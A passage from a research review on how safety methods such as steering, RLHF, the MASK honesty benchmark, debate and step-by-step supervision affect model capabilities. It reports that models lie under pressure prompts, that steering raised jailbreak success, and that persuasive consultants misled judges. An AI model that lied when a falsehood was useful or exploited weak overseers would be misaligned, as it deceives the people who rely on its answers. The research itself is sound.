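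Some of the gain could also come from the wording of the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom created the benchmark, responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that many wrong options are paraphrases of each other, so a model that sees all the options can do well by picking the odd one out. Their new version offers only two options.

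Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues scored each option's probability separately, which rules out the odd-one-out trick but not cues within a single answer. *Judging by the cover*, an online audit of the benchmark, reports that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. The directions for inference-time intervention come from these answers, so they may partly encode a preference for starting with "No". Testing on held-out questions can't detect this, because the cue appears throughout the dataset.

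The gains on other datasets suggest that wording isn't the whole explanation, although Li and colleagues suspect that MMLU improved most because its format resembles TruthfulQA's. Zou and colleagues' directions are better evidence against a fit to the wording because they come from unrelated instructions. But asking for truthful answers might push a model towards cautious or negative phrasing, so a stronger test would use true and false answers with matching styles.

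Steering gains also often fail to last under new conditions. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) set each method's strength once instead of retuning it for every scenario, and even slight perturbations could weaken the effect. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the intended effect often survived unfamiliar prompts, but the side effects grew, especially losses of fluency and relevance to the instructions.

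### MASK and the difference between lying and being wrong

Testing honesty requires knowing what a model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples, most of which combine two kinds of prompt about the same fact. A pressure prompt describes a realistic situation in which a false claim would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Neutral prompts ask about the fact several times. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

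A second language model converts the statement and the belief into a common form. The tested model has lied if the two differ, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the facts, so it can be honest but wrong. The team's hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic verdicts in 86.4% of cases. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but MASK requires only consistent answers.

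The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples on which the model does not lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and lower on honesty (−0.60).

The claim that larger models are less honest is weaker. Evasive answers and examples without a consistent belief don't count as lies, so ignorance raises the honesty score. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest rates of both lying (13.1%) and openly honest answers (13.9%) in the full results. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between scale and honesty weakened. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. As with the 2024 correlations, differences in fine-tuning between models may explain part of the pattern.

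The MASK team then tried two techniques on Llama-2 chat models. Starting the prompt with an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. LoRRA raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Neither technique eliminated lying, and the team reported no capability scores for the modified models.

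Those scores matter here because a technique that damaged the model's knowledge could raise the MASK honesty score by leaving the model with fewer consistent beliefs to contradict. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, a technique can raise the score by making the model more knowledgeable.

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread the steering over many layers, with the greatest strength in the middle. All seven models they tested became more honest on MASK, and Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. Steering just one layer lowered two Qwen models' scores, from 27.0 to 24.4 and from 23.4 to 20.9. The researchers chose their settings on a quarter of MASK but reported averages over all of it, which may inflate the gains. They did not measure effects on general capabilities, so their results give a ΔS but leave ΔC unknown.

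### Small capability effects without a safety gain

Even a well-measured ΔC near zero is no evidence that ΔS is positive. For example, in Li and colleagues' control experiment, pushing LLaMA-7B's activations in a random direction raised cross-entropy only from 2.16 to 2.19, but it also barely changed the main TruthfulQA score, from 30.5% to 31.2%.

Safety can also get worse while capabilities change little. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA by less than 5%, yet jailbreak attacks succeeded more often. Because capabilities changed so little, the researchers argue that steering itself caused the increase, rather than a general decline in the model. A low ΔC is therefore not enough to show that a safety technique is good.

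A technique can also pass both its intended test and an ordinary capability test and still fail under other conditions. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examines steering that makes a model rely on a supplied passage that contradicts what it learned in training. The steered models did this better, and without a passage they answered about as accurately as before. When they were given a distracting passage, their accuracy dropped significantly with every steering method.

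Comparing directions doesn't reliably predict such problems. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the effect that steering one behaviour had on another, so steering for truthfulness may change how a model responds to jailbreaks even if the directions for the two behaviours look unrelated.

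## Preference training: an effect that changes sign with scale

Preference training changes a model's parameters using people's judgments about which answers are better, whereas activation steering adjusts the model while it answers. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard step in turning base models into chat models. Teams that compared models before and after such training have found losses in capability, gains and no change, depending on the size of the model, the training data and how they asked the questions.

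### How RLHF works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning that used about 13,000 prompts.

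Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number r. The standard way to fit such a model is to assume that

P(a labeller prefers answer a to answer b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

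and to adjust the reward model until the labellers' actual choices are as probable as possible. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. Labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of examples, so no reward model could predict every choice.

In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then made high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximises

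r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gives the same answer, and β is a small constant (0.02 for InstructGPT). The second term penalises the model in training for moving far from the supervised model.

The penalty is useful because a reward model only imitates human judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a language model against only one of the two reward models. The two roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training scored the language model's answers higher than the other did, so some of the apparent improvement was overfitting.

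RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the labellers preferred, which may not be safe. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Models trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, while models trained on both sets were very helpful and much less harmful. Much of what InstructGPT learned was to do as the user asked. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic language.

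### What preference metrics measure

The usual metrics for this training are MT-Bench, which is graded by another model, and Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes. Across the chat models in the 2024 study, their correlations with capability were 0.79 and 0.62 respectively. Ren and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising, because people prefer smarter assistants. They add that these preferences mostly concern commercial tasks such as completing code, summarising and copy editing, so "alignment" here amounts to aligning models with business needs. Some of the best base models also beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so strong pretraining can outweigh a lack of preference training.

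An earlier experiment at Anthropic shows how such a correlation can arise when every model receives the same treatment. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), contractors compared answers from five models of about 200 million to 52 billion parameters, all prompted with the same instructions. The team converted about 6,000 comparisons into Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters. Because the instructions were the same for every model, the rise came from scale.

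The preference scores hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two models were equally capable, and attribute the similar scores to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. A preference metric can therefore stop tracking capability once raters can no longer see the difference between models.

None of this determines what RLHF does to any one model.

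### The alignment tax in small and large models

Askell and colleagues discuss the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, a loss they call an alignment tax. They tested a much milder intervention than RLHF. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, then ran models of different sizes with and without it. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They think the long prompt confused the small models.

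On Lambada, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every model size. Changing the question format affected accuracy much more than the prompt did, so the drop is hard to distinguish from a quirk of the test. Askell and colleagues also cautioned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

Bai and colleagues then tried RLHF itself. They compared RLHF models with base models of the same size on average accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Small models lost accuracy. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot) and matched their base models when it also included worked examples (few-shot). Bai and colleagues call the gains an "alignment bonus" and conclude that alignment training essentially does not reduce the capability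 of large models.

Size alone probably did not cause the change of sign. Bai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have suited large models better, because the 52-billion-parameter models had produced most of the answers that people compared. They also explicitly listed the answer options in multiple-choice questions, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Still, they sensibly caution that a performance loss measured in a small model may not exist in a large one, which matters for safety research because it often uses small models, which are cheap.

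The same pattern appeared in programming, although the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python and gave them the ordinary RLHF training in natural language. Small models became worse at HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, and large ones became better. Because RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied, the team worried that the result might depend on the sampling settings, so they tried ten combinations of settings for the largest models, with and without RLHF, and kept the best result for each. The RLHF model still scored higher, but the gains were modest, and a base code model with a few examples in its prompt did slightly better.

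Parameter counts are also a poor guide to where the sign should change today. Askell and colleagues trained their models on 400 billion tokens, so by the compute formula in the first section, their 13-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² operations. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) gives 2 trillion training tokens for Llama-2, so the seven-billion-parameter version took about 8 × 10²², more than twice as much. A model considered small in 2023 may therefore behave like a large model from 2022.

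### InstructGPT's losses and their partial repair

InstructGPT shows that even a very large model can lose skills in preference training. Ouyang and colleagues found that after ordinary PPO training, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on four public tests: the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. They worried that these losses would encourage people to use models that are more capable but not aligned.

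Their remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original task. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in ordinary pretraining text, eight examples for each training episode, and rewarded the model for predicting it. The full objective became

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + γ ln π(z)

where z is a piece of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of this term (27.8 for InstructGPT). The two kinds of examples come from separate pools, so the formula describes averages over both. The change reduced the losses on all four tests, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked the repaired model as much as the unrepaired one.

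Increasing β to keep the model closer to its starting point was a simpler fix, but it worked less well. It reduced the reward substantially and never fully recovered the scores on DROP and SQuAD. The loss of capability therefore depended on the details of training, so RLHF has no single effect on capabilities.

RLHF lowered scores on several benchmarks, but labellers preferred the models trained with it. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By this measure, RLHF helped more than a hundredfold increase in size.

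### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice sections of exams designed for people, such as the SAT and the bar exam, with worked examples in the prompt. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. The comparison leaves out essays and other free-response questions, where the RLHF model's skill at following instructions would have given it an advantage.

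RLHF left GPT-4's exam accuracy nearly unchanged but moved two safety metrics in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the RLHF model was much better, so ΔS was positive. (OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.) On calibration, ΔS was negative. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, but the RLHF model's did not.

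OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and that it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These results come from comparing two products that differ in pretraining as well as in safety work, not from an ablation, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

### Scores at each stage, and the effect of the question format

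Outsiders can repeat such tests on open models at each stage of training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports accuracy on SciQ (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) for a version of Llama-3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and again after PPO. The model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first.

| Test | Way of answering | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO |
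|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Directly | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| GSM8K | With reasoning | 54.8% | 73.9% |
| SciQ | Directly | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| SciQ | With reasoning | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Directly | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | With reasoning | 71.0% | 73.6% |

On GSM8K, a test of school maths, PPO seems to lower accuracy slightly when the model has to answer immediately and raise it by 19 points when the model writes out its working. The drop is about 16 questions out of 1,319, which could be chance, but the gain is much too large for that. Preference training may have taught the model to write better worked solutions, which would not help when it has to answer immediately.

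The gains also depend on the starting model. When Mistral-7B answered directly, PPO changed its accuracy by less than one point on each of the three tests. The "before" model in these comparisons had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, whereas Bai and colleagues and OpenAI compared RLHF models with base models. The table therefore shows the effect of PPO alone.

### Safety training for reasoning models

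Since 2025, much of the work on alignment taxes has concerned reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training made such models better at reasoning but less safe. Later safety training restored their safety but lowered their reasoning scores.

*SAVeR²* (2026) turns the idea into a formula. If J(θ) is the reasoning performance of a model with parameters θ, and θ₀ are its parameters before safety training, the change is

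Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and there is a safety tax whenever Δ is negative. This is the ΔC of the first section, with reasoning as the only capability. A model could pass this test and still have become worse at translation or coding.

The size of the tax also depends on which model supplies θ₀. Suppose a base model scores 30 on a maths test, reasoning training raises the score to 70 and safety training lowers it to 62. Only the comparison with the reasoning model isolates the effect of safety training, and it gives a tax of 8 points. A company that compares its finished product with the base model will instead report a gain of 32 points.

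*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. This conflicts with the 2022 results for large models, and it assumes an answer to a question that experiments should settle. The survey's evidence for a trade-off comes from two safety datasets tried on one reasoning model. The dataset that produced better safety also did more damage to general capabilities. Two datasets are too few to establish a general law, and they may differ in ways other than their effect on safety.

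Safety training may reduce the capabilities of reasoning models more than the RLHF of 2022 would because the data is different. The Anthropic comparisons covered all kinds of requests for help, so they rewarded good answers as well as safe ones. A dataset of harmful requests and refusals doesn't train a model to give good answers to other requests. Reasoning models also start from a different point. A base model has abilities that it often fails to use when asked a question, and preference training can bring them out. Reasoning training has already brought out some of these abilities, so safety training has less room to improve the model and more risk of disrupting it. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require giving the same safety data to base models and reasoning models of the same size.

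The choice of data seems to matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. It also describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that a program can verify.

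The survey reports that Lin and colleagues (a different team from the one behind TruthfulQA) compared several remedies for the losses that ordinary RLHF causes in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different models, worked best. According to the survey, such methods reduce these losses but still leave slight ones.

### Three things to compare

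Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Let C(M, p) be the capability score of model M with prompt p, and let p₀ be the bare question. The raw benchmark effect of a technique T is

ΔC_raw = C(M+T, p₀) − C(M, p₀)

If researchers give each model the prompt that suits it best, they measure something else:

ΔC_best = max over p of C(M+T, p) − max over p of C(M, p)

Suppose a base model scores 40 with the bare question and 58 with a carefully written prompt. After RLHF, it scores 55 with the bare question and 57 with its best prompt. The raw effect is a gain of 15 points, and the best-prompt effect is a loss of 1. Both are correct because RLHF has made the model's abilities much easier to use without giving it new ones.

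The real experiments mostly fit this picture. Bai and colleagues found that large models gained when the prompt had no examples, but not when it did. Their base code model, given a good prompt, did slightly better than the RLHF version. OpenAI's exam comparison, which used worked examples, found almost no difference. However, no team can try every prompt, so measurements of ΔC_best are approximate. Putting more effort into prompting one model than the other biases the result in that model's favour.

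A third comparison is how useful people find the models, and a good prompt does not make GPT-3 as useful as InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons when GPT-3 had no examples in its prompt, and in 71% when it did. This difference may not show up on public benchmarks because they test a different mix of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

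Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks with instructions. Labellers compared answers from these models and from InstructGPT with those of a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time, the FLAN model's 30% and the T0 model's 27%. Training on benchmark tasks therefore did not work well for making a model customers would like, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to which models they will prefer.

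Prompting also has practical drawbacks. *In-Context Alignment* describes a system that gives base Llama-2 suitable examples from a pool of 9,716 prompts and answers. The examples can take up 3,000 of the 4,096 tokens the model can read at once, leaving about 1,000 for the response. To avoid such drawbacks, Askell and colleagues trained a model without the prompt to imitate the same model with it, a method they call context distillation. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

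The best comparison depends on the danger. If the worry is that a determined expert will get dangerous help from a model, ΔC_best is the better guide, because the expert will put effort into the prompt. The raw effect and the preference rate are better guides to what ordinary users will get from a model, and so to how quickly the model will spread.

### Effects on adoption and investment

No benchmark measures how RLHF changed the AI industry. An ablation compares a model with and without a technique, but measuring RLHF's effect on the industry would require comparing the actual world with one in which researchers developed RLHF later or not at all.

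Critics of RLHF research say that it made language models commercially viable. They argue that the safety researchers behind InstructGPT helped ChatGPT arrive much earlier than it otherwise would have. Its release then led Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into the field, which left less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

The amount of compute used to train InstructGPT makes this argument more credible. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). For the largest InstructGPT model, the supervised stage took 4.9 and the PPO stage 60, together less than 2% of that amount. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones. Any company would be interested in making a product far more attractive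 with so little extra compute.

Paul Christiano, lead author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, grants that RLHF makes AI systems more useful. But he thinks avoiding all safety work with this side effect would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays in adoption.

His argument rests on a rough estimate of what would have happened anyway. He guesses that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by about 3%, since additional researchers bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. If 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about whether they advanced capabilities, he expects they would speed up progress by less than 1%, because that is not their goal.

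He proposes weighing the two effects as

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. Compare a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration with one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The second is better whenever 10 − X is greater than 1, so X would have to exceed 9 before the first became the better choice. Christiano complains that people who stress capability side effects have not offered reasonable estimates of this kind.

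Christiano's critics answer that a correct formula can still be a bad rule for making decisions. Researchers want to believe that their own work is good, companies have strong incentives to build more powerful models, and nobody knows X. The critics think a norm of keeping capability gains as small as possible is harder to interpret in one's own favor. Christiano thinks the usual reasons for strict rules don't apply here.

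The critics also doubt that an average applies to RLHF, because a few ideas may account for most of the acceleration. They cite Christiano's own early work on human feedback as an idea from the safety community that became widely used. Christiano replies that RLHF is a simple method and that the field's real inefficiency was its reluctance to spend money on larger models. He thinks that if people concerned about safety sped up progress, they did so mainly by training GPT-3, which was a deliberate advance in capabilities rather than a side effect of safety research.

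This reply is only partly convincing. A simple idea can still bring a product forward by a year or two, and the estimate of less than 1% is for safety research as a whole, not for its most commercially successful result. Other teams' work at the time supports his position better. Bai and colleagues note that Google's LaMDA, from about the same time as InstructGPT, also used human data to fine-tune a large dialogue model. When several companies are close to the same technique, one team's decision to abstain delays it less.

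Christiano also attributes the excitement about ChatGPT to OpenAI's decision to offer it to the public for free, rather than to the research. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without publicity, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. This shows that a company can use the technique without launching a product. But researchers rarely control what their employer does with a technique they develop, and once it is published, they can't control what competitors do with it.

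Whether RLHF broke the critics' own norm depends on what counts as a capability. Some critics say they mean general capabilities, not anything that makes a product more valuable, and that the commercial value of safety has only a small effect on the pace of AI. GPT-4's RLHF raised exam accuracy by 0.3 points, so it would pass a norm based on that measure. Yet these critics use InstructGPT as their main example of safety research that did harm, and the harm they describe came through commercial value. They can avoid the inconsistency by counting helpfulness and instruction following as general capabilities, as some critics and Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk sheet do. But then almost any technique that makes an assistant better at what people ask of it has a capability externality, even if it barely changes the model's knowledge or reasoning.

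## Oversight methods: debate and step-by-step supervision

Preference training depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, their choices may teach a model to give answers that only look right. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways around this problem. In an early experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on hard questions. The participants did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

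Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods are really capability research, because scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two common test sets for oversight research, track capability across models. But oversight methods vary widely. The best-known debate experiments make no model more capable, whereas step-by-step supervision of mathematical reasoning does help a system solve more problems, as its developers openly reported.

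### How a debate works

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Someone who can't solve a problem may still notice when one expert catches another in a mistake. The hope is that when both debaters argue as well as they can, each one's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly.

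Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with science fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. In each of three rounds, the debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a tool marked quotes that matched the text as verified. In the main experiment, each debater drafted 16 versions of every argument, and another model chose the most persuasive.

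Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The researchers also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

| What the judge gets | Accuracy, model as judge | Accuracy, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
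| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For the model judge, debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between seeing only the question and reading the story, compared with about 13% for consultancy.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Choosing the most persuasive argument helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer, but in debates it gave a growing advantage to the side defending the right answer.

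### Judge accuracy and model capability

Let A(J, D, p) be the share of questions that judge J answers correctly with debaters D under protocol p. The effect of debate is

A(J, D, debate) − A(J, D, question only)

which is 28 points for the model judge. J and D are the same finished models in both terms, and nobody changed their parameters. If Khan and colleagues had given either model a maths exam afterwards, its expected score would have been the same as before. As with temperature scaling, ΔC is zero for each model by construction. The debaters already knew the story, and the 28 points measure how much of that knowledge helped the judge.

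Although a judge with debaters answers better than a judge alone, anyone who only wants right answers can ask the strong model directly. A model that read the story scored 92.5%, about 17 points more than the judge scored after a debate. Debate is useful when the supervisor can't assume that the strong model will answer honestly.

QuALITY correlates with capability (0.89) because more capable models are better at answering questions about long texts. The debate experiments use it mainly as a source of questions that have known answers and that the judge can't answer unaided. A better judge still scores higher, since GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than the other judges at every level of debater skill. A comparison of protocols therefore has to use the same judge and debaters throughout, as this one does.

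### Debate without a hidden text

Withholding a story is an artificial way to make a judge weaker. A future system may reason better than its supervisors, and a quotation tool can't settle disputes about reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore used nine sets of questions, including maths, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters in the main experiments, and four models of varying strength were the judges. This table compares debate with the same judge answering alone.

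| Judge | Questions about a text the judge can't see | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues regard consultancy as an easy baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave a statistically significant improvement for only one judge, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence given how many such comparisons the study makes. The evidence for debate as a form of supervision is therefore fairly strong when the judge lacks information but weak when the judge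 lacks skill.

The last row is also evidence that debate is not a general way to get better answers out of a model, since Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate on maths and science questions after watching two copies of itself argue about them. Other researchers have used debate between models to improve reasoning, but Kenton and colleagues cite a comparison in which this worked no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

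Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how developers would use it in training. The model chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text and 84% of text questions with nothing hidden. Judges tended to agree with the model when it was a lone consultant, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with that setup, judges who also heard an opponent were somewhat less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

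Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model is right on 84% of questions and one judge always agrees with it. That judge is 84% accurate. Another judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 85.2%

The two judges are almost equally accurate, but the first would reward every answer and so provide no useful training signal. The second would reward right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. Developers who plan to train on a judge's verdicts need to know its accuracy separately for right and wrong answers.

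### Rewarding steps or final answers

Step-by-step supervision, or process supervision, gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision checks only the final answer. Checking final answers is easy when there is an answer key, but it rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model reaching the correct answer despite a false statement in its reasoning. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12.

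They compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. Their two measures were the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a mistake. Some versions also used a verifier, a second model that scores candidate solutions so that the system can choose among 96 attempts. (It is a reward model of the kind used in RLHF, trained on correctness instead of preferences.)

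| Feedback | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, plus a verifier trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus a verifier trained on individual steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Without a verifier, feedback on the steps barely changed how many problems the model solved but reduced the trace error from 19.8% to 11.4%. The trace errors are noisy because they come from human ratings of 200 solutions per model, and the raters often disagreed.

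Adding a verifier helped the model solve more problems, whichever kind of feedback the verifier had learned from. Verifiers trained only on final answers also agreed more with people's judgments of the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a verifier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

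### When the technique raised a core capability

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison on a harder test, a set of competition-style questions called MATH. They collected about 800,000 labels on individual steps, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study. They fine-tuned one verifier on the step labels and another on final answers, both starting from the GPT-4 base model.

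The step-trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these together:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Ten steps at 0.98 each multiply to a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The system writes many solutions to a problem and submits the one with the highest score.

The system with the step-trained verifier solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems by choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. The system also attempted questions from school exams and maths competitions released after the team had compiled the pretraining data, this time with 100 attempts per question. It solved 72.9% with the step-trained verifier, 63.8% with the verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% by majority vote.

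The 9.1-point gap between the verifiers amounts to about 21 of the 234 questions. The type of feedback may not explain all of it, because the two verifiers also learned from different solutions. The final-answer verifier trained on about ten times as many, while the step labels came mostly from convincing wrong solutions that the team had selected. Lightman and colleagues ran a matched comparison on smaller models, where both kinds of verifier learned from identical solutions and the large step-trained verifier provided the labels instead of humans. Step feedback again gave clearly better results at every amount of data.

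They think the two studies agree, since their curves suggest that a little step feedback and a lot of final-answer feedback work about equally well. If so, the technique has almost no effect on capabilities at one scale of feedback and a large effect at another, and a small pilot study could miss the effect.

The team did not use the verifiers to train the model that writes the solutions, so that model is the same in every comparison. The improvement is in the system that combines the model with a verifier. For one trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of the model's attempts were correct, and the verifier still picked a correct one. Unlike the judge after a debate, this system solved problems that the strong model alone would almost always have got wrong. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) accordingly classes the method as a way of enhancing a model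 after training, and puts its advantage over final-answer feedback at about 8%.

MATH and GSM8K are also two of the twelve benchmarks behind the capability score that Ren and colleagues use, so a gain in maths would raise that score directly, but only slightly. If the twelve weights are roughly equal, each is about 0.29. A system that improves by one standard deviation on MATH and nowhere else would then gain about 0.29 points, a tenth of the score's standard deviation of about 2.9. The experiments show a strong effect on mathematical and scientific problem solving, but they don't establish how far it extends to other skills.

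### The safety case for step feedback

Lightman and colleagues argue that step feedback is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit flaws in how people measure them. Because step feedback also increased the number of problems solved, they say it has a "negative alignment tax" and expect this to encourage adoption.

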